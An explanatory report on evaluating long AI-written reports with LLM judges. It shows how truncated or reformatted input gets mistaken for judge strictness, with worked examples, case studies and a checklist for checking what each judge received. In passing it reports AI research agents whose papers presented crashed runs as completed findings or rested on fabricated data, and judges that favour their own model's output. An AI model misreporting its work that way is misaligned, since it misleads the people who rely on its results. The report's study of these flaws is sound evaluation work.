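# Separating the effect of the judge model from the effect of truncated input when LLMs grade long reports

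## How a long report reaches an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a large language model that receives a text and instructions and returns a score or verdict. Researchers and companies use LLM judges to grade what other AI systems write because human grading is slow and expensive. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) paid about 2,260 US dollars for expert scores of 640 documents when they built the test set for *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. A developer who relied on such scores would have to pay again for every new version of a system.

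Many judges score from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Some setups give the judge one text at a time and ask for a number (pointwise scoring). Others give it two texts and ask which is better (pairwise comparison), or give it several and ask for a ranking (listwise ranking).

Two LLM judges may give the same report different scores because one is stricter or better at spotting a weak argument. They may also have received different text, because the software that passes a long report to a judge often cuts or reformats it. The scores alone do not show which of these happened.

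A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a thousand English words come to roughly 1,300 tokens. The model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in and produce in one call. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) describes growth in context windows from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 and even a million, and *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) gives a figure of 10 million for Llama 4, an open model from Meta. Most single reports would fit easily into windows of that size, but some judges have smaller windows, and the program that calls the judge may apply a much lower limit of its own, sometimes without its users knowing. In this report, truncation means the removal of part of the judge's input by any such limit, whether or not anyone intended or recorded it.

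### How long the reports are

LLM judges became trusted because of their results on short texts. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn questions, in 2023 and found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. The answers in MT-Bench average 194 tokens, about 150 words. Chen and colleagues also measured six other benchmarks for judges, and the longest average was 446 tokens.

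Their own benchmark, LongJudgeBench, contains 1,966 outputs with an average length of 9,250 tokens, nearly fifty times the MT-Bench figure. Human experts supplied the reference judgments. The lengths differ a good deal by dataset:

| Material | Dataset | Outputs | Format | Mean tokens | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | DeepResearch Bench | 200 | Pointwise | 18,013 | 9,605 |
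| Research reports | RealDeepResearch | 640 | Pointwise | 10,131 | 9,610 |
| Scientific surveys | SurGE | 164 | Listwise | 28,758 | 35,949 |
| Creative writing | WritingPreferenceBench | 526 | Pairwise | 3,509 | 2,179 |
| Long reasoning | VerifyBench | 316 | Pointwise | 3,053 | 1,693 |
| Clinical reviews | MA | 120 | Pairwise | 4,764 | 4,516 |

Some reports are much longer than the average. Reports in the DeepResearch Bench set range from about 2,000 tokens to about 158,000, so the longest would overflow a 128,000-token context window even without the grading instructions.

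Judges did poorly on this material. Chen and colleagues tested 32 combinations of judge model and prompt. For most datasets, they measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the judge and the experts preferred the same text. The best combination reached 0.67 and the mean was 0.56, while guessing between two texts would give 0.5. Accuracy did not fall steadily with length in every dataset, so length alone does not explain the low figures.

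### From file to verdict

An agent is a model that searches, calls tools and writes over many steps. When it finishes a research report, the result is a file, perhaps a Word document or a web page, with headings, tables and charts. Many judges receive plain text, so a program first converts the file. A careless conversion turns tables into strings of numbers without columns and drops the charts. Sometimes this content is lost long before the judging. The public, human-scored part of DeepResearch Bench holds its reports as plain strings, without figures or layout, and Chen and colleagues built RealDeepResearch partly to keep the original Word files. In other cases the evaluators choose to leave content out. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scored text and tables and left images and charts for future work, so its judge would miss a main result that appeared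 only in a chart.

Next, the program assembles the prompt from a template. NVIDIA's developer documentation page *Evaluate with LLM-as-a-Judge* has a simple example. A fixed message describes the model as an expert judge and lists the permitted labels for quality and completeness. A second message has one slot for the question and one for the response. The program fills the slots and sends the prompt to the model.

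Templates for long reports usually hold more than that. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, a judge J takes an instruction I and a content C and returns a pair:

J(I, C) = (e, z)

Here e is an optional explanation and z is the verdict. The content C is the text or texts being judged. The instruction I contains the original task and the required form of the verdict, and it may also contain a rubric, weights for the criteria, a reference answer or a whole expert-written report for comparison. The judge input is I and C as the judge receives them. They share one context window, so each addition to the instruction leaves less room for the report.

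SurGE illustrates how quickly long reports can fill a judge's context window. For each topic, the judge ranks four surveys: one by human authors, averaging 23,419 tokens, and three by automated systems, averaging 47,028, 42,429 and 2,156. Together they come to about 115,000 tokens, which would leave about 13,000 of a 128,000-token window for the instruction and the reply. That margin is uncertain because Chen and colleagues counted with one particular tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and another model's tokenizer will count the same surveys differently.

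When the input is too long, the provider's server may reject the request, or the calling program may shorten the text before sending it. Rejection is easier to notice because it produces an error message, while a shortened report gets a score that looks like any other.

Developers commonly limit the number of tokens in the judge's reply as well, and with many providers the model's hidden reasoning counts toward that limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the judge write a detailed rationale before its verdict, so that superficial cues have less influence. This is sensible, but it puts the score at the end of the reply, so a judge that reaches its output limit during the rationale never gives a score.

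Finally, a program extracts the verdict from the judge's reply. In their plainest prompt for DeepResearch Bench, Chen and colleagues ask for JSON, a machine-readable format, with one field for an overall score from 0 to 10. Mistral, a French AI company, gives developers code that parses the reply into a score and a comment. It also suggests scoring each output several times and averaging the results, because a judge can give the same output different scores.

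Sometimes a judge produces no verdict. Chen and colleagues found two causes. Some prompts overflowed the context window, especially when they combined long outputs, references and rubrics, and some judges refused on safety grounds, mainly when RealDeepResearch questions touched on criminal law. The failures were concentrated in a few combinations of model, prompt type and dataset, and the researchers counted each one as an incorrect judgment. A small open-source evaluation tool instead leaves a failed run out of the average and records a warning, according to its documentation page, *judge results*.

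How overflows are scored changes the reported accuracy. Suppose a judge agrees with the experts on 60 of 90 reports, and ten more reports exceed its context window. Its accuracy is 0.60 if those ten count as errors and 0.67 if they are dropped. Counting them makes a small window look like poor judgment, but dropping them removes what are probably the longest reports, and a reader can't tell that from the average. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges in LongJudgeBench, reached an accuracy of 0.23 on the structure of SurGE surveys with the plainest prompt. Overflows, mishandled ties and a real preference for the worse survey would all push accuracy below 0.5, and the accuracy alone doesn't show which of them occurred.

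### How programs cut a report

The parts of a report that the judge can assess depend on where the program cuts it. A report of 10,000 tokens, close to the median for both research-report datasets in LongJudgeBench, might have a summary of 500 tokens, background of 1,500, a method section of 2,000, findings of 3,000, limitations of 1,000 and references of 2,000. The program allows only 5,000 tokens for the report.

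The simplest way to cut a report is to keep the beginning and drop the rest. The judge then receives the summary, the background, the method and the first third of the findings, but not the limitations or references. If the rubric rewards candour about weaknesses or support from sources, the report will lose points for lacking sections that its author did write. This doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw in the judge, which has no good way to distinguish a cut report from an unfinished one unless it is told that text is missing.

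Some programs keep the beginning and the end of a report and remove the middle, on the theory that introductions and conclusions matter most. With 2,500 tokens kept from each end, the imagined report retains its summary, its background, a quarter of its method, the second half of its limitations and its full list of references, but loses all of its findings. The result may look more complete than a report that stops abruptly, because it has a proper opening and ending. A judge might therefore score it well on organisation but would find very little depth.

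A third practice is to set separate token limits for the report and for each source or tool result (the text that a search or another tool returned to the agent). This often cuts out evidence. Fan and colleagues check factuality by pairing each claim in a report with the source it cites, and the judge returns 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. If a program kept only the opening pages of each source, a claim based on a table near the end would get −1, which would be correct for the text the judge received but wrong for the full source.

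A cap can also limit the number of items judged. To measure repetition, Fan and colleagues had the judge compare paragraphs two at a time, and they limited the comparisons to 30 per report because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of paragraphs. A report with nine paragraphs already has 36 pairs, and one with 40 has 780, of which the judge would compare less than 4%. Reports by Google's Gemini averaged 29.5 comparisons, so nearly all of them must have been at or close to the cap, while those by Perplexity, a search company, averaged 20.4. The repetition score for a long report is therefore based on a much smaller share of its pairs than the score for a short one.

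The last common method is to shorten the report until the request goes through. The program sends the full text and, if it receives an error, removes a slice and tries again. The amount removed therefore depends on the judge. With the same code, report and settings, a judge with a large context window gets the whole report on the first attempt, while one with a small window gets only what is left after several rounds of trimming. You can't tell from the settings alone that the two judges read different text.

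*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests deliberately cutting responses to a fixed length as one remedy for judges that favour longer answers. This may do little harm when two chat replies differ mainly in padding, but with research reports it replaces one distortion with another, because systems write at very different lengths. On the same 100 questions, Fan and colleagues found that Perplexity's reports averaged 1,245 tokens and Gemini's 9,235. A limit of 5,000 tokens would leave the average Perplexity report whole but remove almost half of the average Gemini report. This is differential truncation, in which a length limit removes more from one system's material than from another's.

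### Judge effect, input effect and confounding

The judge effect is the change in score when a different judge scores the same input. The input effect is the change in score when the judge stays the same and its input changes, for instance because a program cut the report in half. The two effects can occur together and offset each other, so a lenient judge that sees a badly cut report may give the same score as a strict judge that sees the whole one.

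Confounding means that two possible causes changed together, so the result can't show how much each contributed. LongJudgeBench has an example unrelated to truncation. Across all judges and prompts, accuracy averaged 0.65 on DeepResearch Bench, whose reports are plain text, and 0.45 on RealDeepResearch, whose reports keep their Word formatting. The formatting may have lowered accuracy, but this comparison can't isolate its effect, because RealDeepResearch also mixes Chinese and English where the other set is all Chinese, and its human experts scored different qualities on a different scale. Chen and colleagues say only that realistic structure and multilingual content may be behind the lower figure.

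Judges have known biases even when their inputs are complete and identical. They may favour a text for its position in the prompt or for its length, and they tend to prefer their own model's output. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes this self-preference as particularly worrying for evaluation. The strength of a bias varies from judge to judge, so it is part of the judge effect. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, Kimi-K2.6 contradicted its earlier choice in 10.6% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini in 78.7%.

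## Why comparing judges on different inputs misleads

The invented example below needs only four scores to show how the judge effect and the input effect combine. Each of two judges scores the same reports twice, once in full and once after a program has truncated them. S(J, X) is the average score, from 0 to 100, that judge J gives the reports when X is its input.

| | Full reports | Cut reports | Input effect |
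|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 72 | 61 | 11 |
| Judge B | 70 | 52 | 18 |
| Judge effect (A minus B) | 2 | 9 | |

With all four scores, an evaluator can see the effects of both the judge and the truncation. Judge A gives slightly higher scores than judge B on full reports and much higher scores on cut ones. Cutting the reports lowers their scores by 11 points with A and 18 with B.

Now suppose the evaluator has only two of the scores. A gave the full reports 72, and B gave 52 after the calling program trimmed the reports to fit B's smaller context window. The two judges never differ by more than 9 points on the same text, but an evaluator who doesn't know about the trimming would naturally conclude that B is 20 points stricter than A.

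An unmatched comparison can also reverse which judge looks more generous. If B had read the full reports and A the truncated ones, B's score would be 70 and A's would be 61. B would look more generous by 9 points, even though A gives the higher score when both judges read the same version.

### Two ways to split the gap

The gap of 20 points is S(A, full) − S(B, cut). To split it into a judge effect and an input effect, the evaluator needs one of the two missing scores. With B's score on full reports, the split is:

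S(A, full) − S(B, cut) = [S(A, full) − S(B, full)] + [S(B, full) − S(B, cut)]

20 = 2 + 18

This assigns 2 points to the judge and 18 to the input. With A's score on cut reports, it is:

S(A, full) − S(B, cut) = [S(A, full) − S(A, cut)] + [S(A, cut) − S(B, cut)]

20 = 11 + 9

Here 11 points go to the input and 9 to the judge. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The first takes the judge effect on full reports and the input effect with B, while the second takes the input effect with A and the judge effect on cut reports. The results would match if both judges lost the same number of points when the reports were cut. B loses 7 more than A, and this difference is the interaction:

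interaction = [S(B, full) − S(B, cut)] − [S(A, full) − S(A, cut)] = 18 − 11 = 7

Comparing the judge effects gives the same figure, 9 − 2 = 7. The whole gap is therefore 2 points from changing the judge alone, 11 from changing the input alone, and 7 that appear only when both change. Averaging the two splits divides those 7 points equally, which gives 5.5 points to the judge and 14.5 to the input. But this is only a convention, and A and B don't differ by 5.5 points on either version of the reports.

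Which figure matters depends on the decision. For choosing a judge in a system that always delivers full reports, the relevant judge effect is 2. If the truncation can't be fixed, it is 9. For deciding whether to pay for a version of B with a longer context window, the relevant figure is 18.

None of these figures can be worked out from the scores 72 and 52 alone. The entire gap comes from the judge if B would also have given the full reports 52, and from the input if B would have given them 72. B might even have given them 80, which would make it the more generous judge and mean that truncation lowered its score by 28 points. Scoring more reports in the same way would measure the 20-point gap more precisely, but it would not separate the judge's effect from the input's. Real scores also vary by chance, so even an evaluator with scores for all four combinations of judge and input needs intervals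 around the estimated effects.

### When the effects cancel

If B's scores were 83 on full reports and 72 on cut ones, and A's stayed at 72 and 61, B would score 11 points higher than A on either version, and cutting would lower the score by 11 points with either judge. The interaction would be zero, so both ways of splitting the gap would give the same result. But if A read the full reports and B the cut ones, both would give 72 and the gap would disappear.

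An evaluator hoping to replace an expensive judge A with a cheaper judge B might take the equal scores as proof that the two are interchangeable. The evaluator would discover the mistake when someone fixed the truncation and every score from B rose by 11 points. The inputs therefore need checking even when the scores are equal.

Cutting a report can also raise its score, because the cut can remove weak material as easily as strong material. In the previous section's imagined example, the judge receives only the first 5,000 tokens of a 10,000-token report. If the later findings contradict the summary, or half the references are invented, the judge can't detect those flaws, and the cut report could well score higher than the full one.

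Truncation can also raise a judge's scores on some criteria and lower them on others. A judge might give a lower score for completeness because the limitations section is missing, and a higher one for consistency because a contradictory table is missing. The total might barely change, and an evaluator who looked only at it would conclude that truncation did no harm.

### One judge can still misrank systems

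Using the same judge for every AI system removes the judge effect from the comparison, but truncation can still change the ranking if it cuts some systems' reports more than others. In another invented example, system P writes reports of 4,000 tokens and system Q writes reports of 9,000. On full text, the judge gives P 68 and Q 75. A limit of 5,000 tokens leaves P's reports whole but removes 4,000 tokens from each of Q's. Q's score falls to 62, so P leads by 6 points instead of trailing by 7.

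observed lead of Q = lead on full text − (points Q loses − points P loses)

−6 = 7 − (13 − 0)

Truncation reverses the order of two systems when the higher-scoring one loses more points than the other and the difference is larger than its lead on full text. This is most likely when the systems are similar in quality but their reports differ greatly in length. It can also happen when the reports are equally long. If one system puts its main result on the first page and another builds up to it, the same cut will lower the second system's score more.

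Truncated input can also make judges appear to disagree. Suppose a judge with a large context window ranks Q first and one with a small window ranks P first. They may seem to reward different qualities, even though they would agree if both received the full reports.

### When the judge and its input change together

*YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) describes an AI system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. The study compared it with two earlier systems, MLR-Agent and AI Scientist V2, on ten research tasks, and ran each system with three Claude models. Four judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.6) scored every paper from 1 to 10. The evaluation program tried to give each judge the task, the paper, the code, the result files and the experiment logs. When a request was too long for a judge, the program shortened the combined code, results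 and logs by cutting from the end, then tried again. It always kept the task and the paper whole.

This protects the most important text, but it means that two judges may have scored different versions of the same submission. The published scores average the results from four judges, each of which graded whatever material it could accept. On the overall score, YouRA beat MLR-Agent by 0.85 points and AI Scientist V2 by 0.64, averaged over the 30 combinations of task and Claude model. These figures support the claim that YouRA scored higher under this procedure, but they don't show how large its lead would be if every judge had received all the material, or how much the judges would differ on identical material.

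Woo and colleagues warn that truncation may disadvantage papers with extensive code, result files or logs. If YouRA produces more of this material than its rivals, its true lead could be larger than the published one. But truncation could also have helped YouRA, because judges use code and logs to find faults, and they can't flag a crashed run if the log that records the crash has been cut. When the researchers removed the component that decides whether YouRA should continue or retry, judges repeatedly flagged failed or crashed runs that the papers presented as completed findings.

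Truncation matters more for some criteria than for others. A judge can assess clarity from the paper alone, but to assess soundness it must also check whether the code matches the paper and whether the results are real. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model, YouRA led MLR-Agent by 0.08 points on clarity (7.50 against 7.42) and by 1.50 on soundness (3.98 against 2.48). Better experiments would produce this pattern, but the lead is largest on a criterion that truncation could distort.

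Another check in the same study makes it less likely that truncation explains YouRA's whole lead. Two coding agents explored each experiment folder, so the material did not have to fit into a single prompt, and classified the data behind each paper as real, synthetic or fabricated. Both agents found real data behind 27 of YouRA's 30 papers, compared with 11 for MLR-Agent and 17 for AI Scientist V2. Use of real data is a much narrower measure than overall quality, but YouRA led on it too.

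When a judge is an agent that opens files, its input also depends on the software it runs in. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) compared two such judges on Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 scientific papers. The benchmark's official judge, GPT-6-Astra running in OpenAI's Codex, inspects each agent's files and checks the paper against integrity criteria, such as whether the reported numbers match recorded results. A submission passes this stage only if it meets every applicable criterion.

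The researchers had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, regrade 30 of the 135 submissions with the same prompt, rubric and grading code. The official judge had passed 6 of the 30. The second judge passed 12, including seven that the official judge had failed, and failed one that the official judge had passed. Chance is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. When either judge graded a submission more than once, its grades matched on at least 93% of the criteria, while the two judges' grades matched each other on 82%.

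But the second judge also ran in a different harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and had different restrictions on which files it could open. In a four-cell table with the two models as rows and the two setups as columns, the study would fill only the two cells on the diagonal. Opus 5.5 may be more lenient. It may also have missed files in which the official judge found a contradiction, and in an integrity check a missed contradiction helps the paper. Restricted access could also hurt the paper, since a judge that can't find the source of a number may decide that the number has none.

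Alfaqeeh and colleagues are careful about this. They call the comparison one between judge configurations and state that it can't isolate the effect of the judge's vendor. A reader might otherwise see self-preference in the results, because the second judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's own agents:

| Maker of the graded agents | Criteria failed, official judge | Criteria failed, second judge |
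|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight developers | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The differences in leniency between these groups were not statistically significant, and even significant differences could have come from the harness. The number of passes depended heavily on the configuration, but the three groups ranked in the same order under both configurations. The sample excluded submissions with more than 5 GB of files, so the result may not hold for the largest submissions, where restrictions on file access could matter most.

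### When the cut and uncut texts are different texts

Keeping the judge fixed doesn't isolate the effect of truncation if the cut texts and the whole texts come from different sources. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested how often 13 judges chose the same piece of code as a human developer, using 500 examples each of code completions, chat answers and edits to existing code. For six judges with short input limits, they calculated accuracy separately on prompts that fit and those they had to cut. These prompts are shorter than most research reports, but an evaluator of long reports could easily use the same design.

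| Judge | Limit in tokens | Completions, fit / cut (%) | Chat, fit / cut (%) | Edits, fit / cut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atla Selene 1 Mini | 2,048 | 42.2 / 19.0 | 29.7 / 16.3 | 36.2 / 25.7 |
| Atla Selene 1 | 4,096 | 47.3 / 18.2 | 33.3 / 22.1 | 36.6 / 34.6 |
| Prometheus 2 | 2,048 | 33.5 / 21.3 | 37.0 / 24.0 | 28.3 / 23.8 |
| Skywork Critic | 4,096 | 49.4 / 31.8 | 52.1 / 51.1 | 33.8 / 25.2 |
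| PairRM | 2,048 | 53.8 / 48.5 | 52.6 / 50.7 | 50.0 / 45.8 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 3,000 | 54.6 / 100.0 | 46.2 / 53.8 | 47.2 / 42.9 |

Accuracy was lower on the cut prompts in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and Mittal and colleagues conclude that performance degrades when a prompt must be cut. That may be true, but the cut and uncut groups contain different prompts. The cut ones are longer and may be harder to judge even for a model that can read them whole. If a judge with a large context window also did worse on the long prompts, difficulty would explain at least part of the drop.

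The groups also differ between judges. A 3,000-token prompt is within Selene 1's limit but exceeds Selene 1 Mini's, so the difference between their drops is not an interaction in the sense of the four-cell example. Some groups are very small. The paper's overall accuracies imply that only about 22 of the 500 completion prompts exceeded Selene 1's limit, so its 18.2% accuracy on them represents four correct answers. Mittal and colleagues warn that with 500 examples per setting, their preference estimates are variable.

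GRM-Gemma-2B had a perfect score on cut completions but was right only 54.6% of the time on completions it could read whole. By the same arithmetic, the perfect score rests on about 68 prompts, too many for luck. The researchers had kept only completions for which the developer chose the second of two suggestions, so a judge that defaulted to the second suggestion would always be marked correct. It is a guess that GRM-Gemma-2B did this, but its perfect score affects the ranking of judges. It has the highest overall accuracy on completions, 60.8%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 55.6%, but its accuracy on the prompts that fit would not have put it first.

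Mittal and colleagues conclude that truncation is unlikely to be the only reason for these judges' weak results, and their study supports this. Even on prompts that fit, the judges mostly fell short of the best judge in the study. In the chat setting, Selene 1 reached 33.3% on such prompts, while the best judge reached 57.6% overall.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) also compares truncated texts with complete ones, but its texts were cut off while the graded models were writing them. The researchers trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to coach dental hygiene students, and had five judges score each model's answers to 200 scenarios on seven metrics. Qwen3-8B reached the 1,536-token answer limit in 35 answers, 24 after training on 2,000 examples and 11 after training on the full set of 3,800. Granite-4.1-8B never reached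 it.

All five judges received the same truncated answers, so their scores can show how differently judges react to truncation. The judges scored instruction following from 0 to 1. On average, Granite-4.2-30B scored the truncated answers 0.17 points lower than the other answers from the same two versions of Qwen3-8B, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.68 points lower.

The study can't show how much of either drop came from truncation. DeShong and colleagues say their comparison mixes the effect of truncation with the properties of the Qwen versions that produced the truncated answers. They also found that nearly all of these answers gave their feedback and then drifted into repeated, unrelated or fabricated text. The limit probably cut off more text like this. If so, the low scores reflect the bad text that remained and have little to do with the missing text.

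This may also explain why GPT-6.1 Sol gave the truncated answers a slightly higher average score for completeness than the others (0.807 against 0.781). DeShong and colleagues call this the wrong direction and count it against the judge. If the feedback was complete before the rambling began, there was no strong reason for the completeness score to fall. With only 35 truncated answers, the difference of 0.026 could also be chance.

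The truncated answers also affected the choice between the two models. Among the fully trained versions, Granite-4.1-8B scored better in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and metric. When the researchers left out Qwen3-8B's 11 truncated answers, that number fell to 26. Leaving them out makes sense if the token limit was just an artifact of the test, but it hides a real fault if Qwen3-8B would also ramble with real students. DeShong and colleagues report both counts and describe their choice of Granite-4.1-8B as a tentative preference that depends partly on the truncated answers.

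## Checking what each judge was actually given

An evaluator can catch most of these problems before interpreting any score by following each report from the file the agent wrote to the judge's reply and noting where text disappears. A program can do nearly all of this. The check should cover every judge and every graded system, including those with scores that look normal.

### The check, step by step

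Saving the final prompt exactly as the program sends it, after all conversion and trimming, provides a record of what was sent, which may differ from what the settings specify. A simple text comparison then shows whether the prompt contains the whole report. If the program converts Word files to plain text, a person should also compare a few converted reports with the originals, because a lost chart leaves no trace in the plain text. The saved prompt can't show whether the judge's server drops text later.

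The next step is to compute a hash of the report as it appears in each judge's prompt. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one character of the text changes the code. If the hashes match, the judges received the same text, though it could have been truncated in the same way for both. A separate hash of the whole prompt will also detect differences in the rubric or the instructions.

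The program should also record the length of each report before and after cutting:

share removed = (length before − length after) / length before

The evaluator needs this figure for each report, along with averages for each judge and each graded system, because an overall average can hide uneven truncation. With equal numbers of reports from systems P and Q in the earlier example, the limit removes 31% of the text overall, but 44% of Q's text and none of P's. The share removed doesn't show which parts of a report were lost.

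Most providers return a stop reason with each reply, a code that shows whether the model finished normally, reached its output limit or refused. Evaluators should record it for both the agent's report and the judge's verdict, so they can identify any that are unfinished. The code doesn't show whether the judge's input was cut, because a judge that received half a report can still finish its reply normally.

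Before each call, the program should test that the prompt fits:

prompt tokens + tokens reserved for the reply ≤ context window

The evaluator should count the prompt's tokens with the judge's own tokenizer and compare the count with the context window set on the server, which may be smaller than the model's advertised maximum. This test catches overflows, but a report that a script has already cut to 5,000 tokens will pass it. After the call, the evaluator can compare this count with the input count that the server returns. A much lower count from the server suggests that it dropped some of the text.

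The last step tests the full path from report to judge. The evaluator adds a unique sentence to the end of a long report, such as "The archive code is amber-7319", and sends the report through the normal scoring program, but asks the judge to return the code instead of a score. If the judge can't, the end of the report probably didn't reach it. The judge may also have overlooked the sentence, so the evaluator should repeat the test with a short report. A correct answer shows only that the end arrived. Some programs remove the middle or the beginning, so the test needs codes there too. The evaluator should run this test separately from the real scoring, because an odd sentence in a report could affect its score.

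### Where length limits hide

Both the script that calls the judge and the logs it reads from can limit how much text the judge receives. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, found both kinds of limit in a single evaluation. Twelve language models answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, and phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model, judged their 4,128 answers to three of the four types of question. These answers are much shorter than research reports, but the limits were also short.

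The program that collected the answers saved at most 200, 300 or 500 characters of each, depending on the script. Of the 4,128 saved answers, 554 (13.4%) were exactly as long as their cap allowed, which suggests that the program had cut them. The share was 31.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.3% for two other models. Because the judge was later given these saved answers, comparing its prompts with them would not have revealed the missing text. The prompts have to be compared with the model's original output.

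The judge's script then applied a second cap, which Pall had not disclosed. It allowed 600 characters for the question, 300 for the reference answer and 500 for the model's answer. Cutting the reference can do as much harm as cutting the model's answer, because the judge may no longer have the fact it needs to check that answer.

Pall removed this cap and had phi4-mini rejudge the 449 rows where the cap had shortened the reference or the answer. The verdict changed in 52 of them (about 12%). Nineteen answers went from incorrect to correct, and 33 went from correct to incorrect. The net change was only 14 verdicts out of 4,128, about a third of a percentage point, so the problem would have been almost invisible in the overall pass rate. The cap affected the twelve models unequally, with the shortened rows concentrated in the files of five. Some of the 52 verdicts might have changed on any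 rerun, and repeating the judging with unchanged inputs would show how many to expect.

The corrected script sets the judge's context window separately for each run. It finds the longest combination of question, reference and answer, estimates its length in tokens, and adds a 25% margin and 150 tokens for the reply. For this run, the window was 2,048 tokens. The script also tests whether each prompt fits, which all 4,128 did, and records the results in a file that Pall released with the data.

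This fix could not restore text already missing from the logs, so Pall repeated the main analysis on the 190 questions for which every model's answer was shorter than its cap. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B still came last when a program matched answers to the reference text, and it still tied for first when an answer could pass by either text matching or the judge's verdict.

The original data also lacked stop reasons, so it could not show which answers had reached the models' own output limits. Pall reran eleven of the models with a common limit of 512 tokens and recorded the stop reasons. Text-matching accuracy changed by at most 4.2 points for ten models but rose by 10.59 points for DeepSeek. The cause is unclear because the rerun changed several things at once, including the output limit, the logging cap and, for five models, the route used to call them. Recording stop reasons in the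 first run would have avoided part of this uncertainty.

A local model server can limit how much text a judge receives even when the evaluator's code sets no limit. Ollama runs language models on the user's own machine. According to its *Context length* page, the default context window depends on the graphics card's memory: about 4,000 tokens with less than 24 GiB, 32,000 with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 with more. The same script could therefore give a judge a whole report on one machine and only part of it on another. Another Ollama help page gives the default as 4,096 tokens without mentioning memory. An evaluator should set the window explicitly, because 4,096 tokens would not hold a typical research report.

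An over-long prompt may not produce an error. According to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a lesson in an online course, Ollama drops the oldest messages until the prompt fits and records this only in its debugging log. The judge could then correctly repeat a code planted at the end of the report even though earlier material was gone. Such software changes often, so it's safer to test the installed version than to rely on a description of it.

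The judge's output limit also needs checking, because hidden reasoning can use it up. When Pall sent a test request to the DeepSeek model, the reply had a filled reasoning field but an empty answer field. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) examined replies in which seven judges, grading from 1 to 10, gave no usable score. For each judge, more than half of these replies either expressed the score in words or reached the output limit before giving it.

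The same kind of limit can cut the text the judge grades. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports that output limits truncated 65% of the answers to MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 57% of those to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The judge typically gave the truncated answers a 0 or 1, and only a 2 counted as correct. The paper recommends limits that truncate fewer than 5% of answers. Even 5% could be too many for comparing systems if one system wrote all the truncated answers.

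### How failed replies become scores

When a judge's reply is empty or unreadable, the program needs a rule for handling it. Suppose a judge is asked to score 100 reports from 1 to 5, 20 replies fail, and the other 80 give an average score of 4. The average is 4.0 if the program leaves out the failures, 3.8 if it counts each as a 3, and 3.2 if it counts each as a zero. An evaluator who doesn't know the rule could mistake the rule's effect for strictness or leniency in the judge.

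All of these rules are in use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) labels a failed judgment "unknown" and gives it a score of 0. A default in the middle of the scale is harder to notice than a zero, and it can make a broken judge look better than a working one.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to human ratings. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the scoring program filled in a 3 for every quality. Because 3 was close to the human average, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the program selected that rewrite as the best.

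Leaving failures out of an average can also hide how few questions were scored. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), the judge, Anthropic's Claude, refused to score two of the six safety questions regardless of the answer. The published safety average therefore came from four questions, with nothing to indicate this. The researchers later printed the number of scored questions beside each average and added a count of refusals.

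A program can read the wrong score even from a complete verdict. The program in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) searched each reply for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT", so it counted 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and none incorrect. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read wrong answers themselves. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found another problem in judges that returned valid but empty JSON, which a program can read without an error.

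An evaluator should save the raw replies and count the refused, empty, unfinished and unreadable ones separately for each judge and graded system. It also helps to check how often each score occurs, because an unexpected cluster of 3s or an absence of failing grades is a reason to read the judge's replies.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) shows how a default rule and a shortened input can both limit a study's conclusions. One model wrote solutions to 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and three judges, called reviewers in the paper, accepted or rejected each solution. If a judge rejected a solution, the first model revised it once. The judges were the first model itself, gpt-oss-20b (a mid-sized model), and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

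In an initial run, the provider's limit of 8,000 tokens per minute cut off gpt-oss-20b's reviews on 29% of the problems, and the program counted the resulting empty text as acceptance. To stay within the limit, Tanveer removed some instructions from the reviewers' prompt and kept only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, with a note that earlier steps were missing. All three reviewers then reviewed every problem again using the same shortened text, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But the final results come from reviewers who often saw only the end of a solution.

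Shortening the prompt affected the weak reviewer most. With the original prompt, it had returned mostly empty text. With the shorter one, it wrote fluent reviews but rejected only two solutions and changed none of the 100 final answers. Tanveer limits this finding to the shortened prompt and doesn't claim that the model would be equally ineffective with full solutions.

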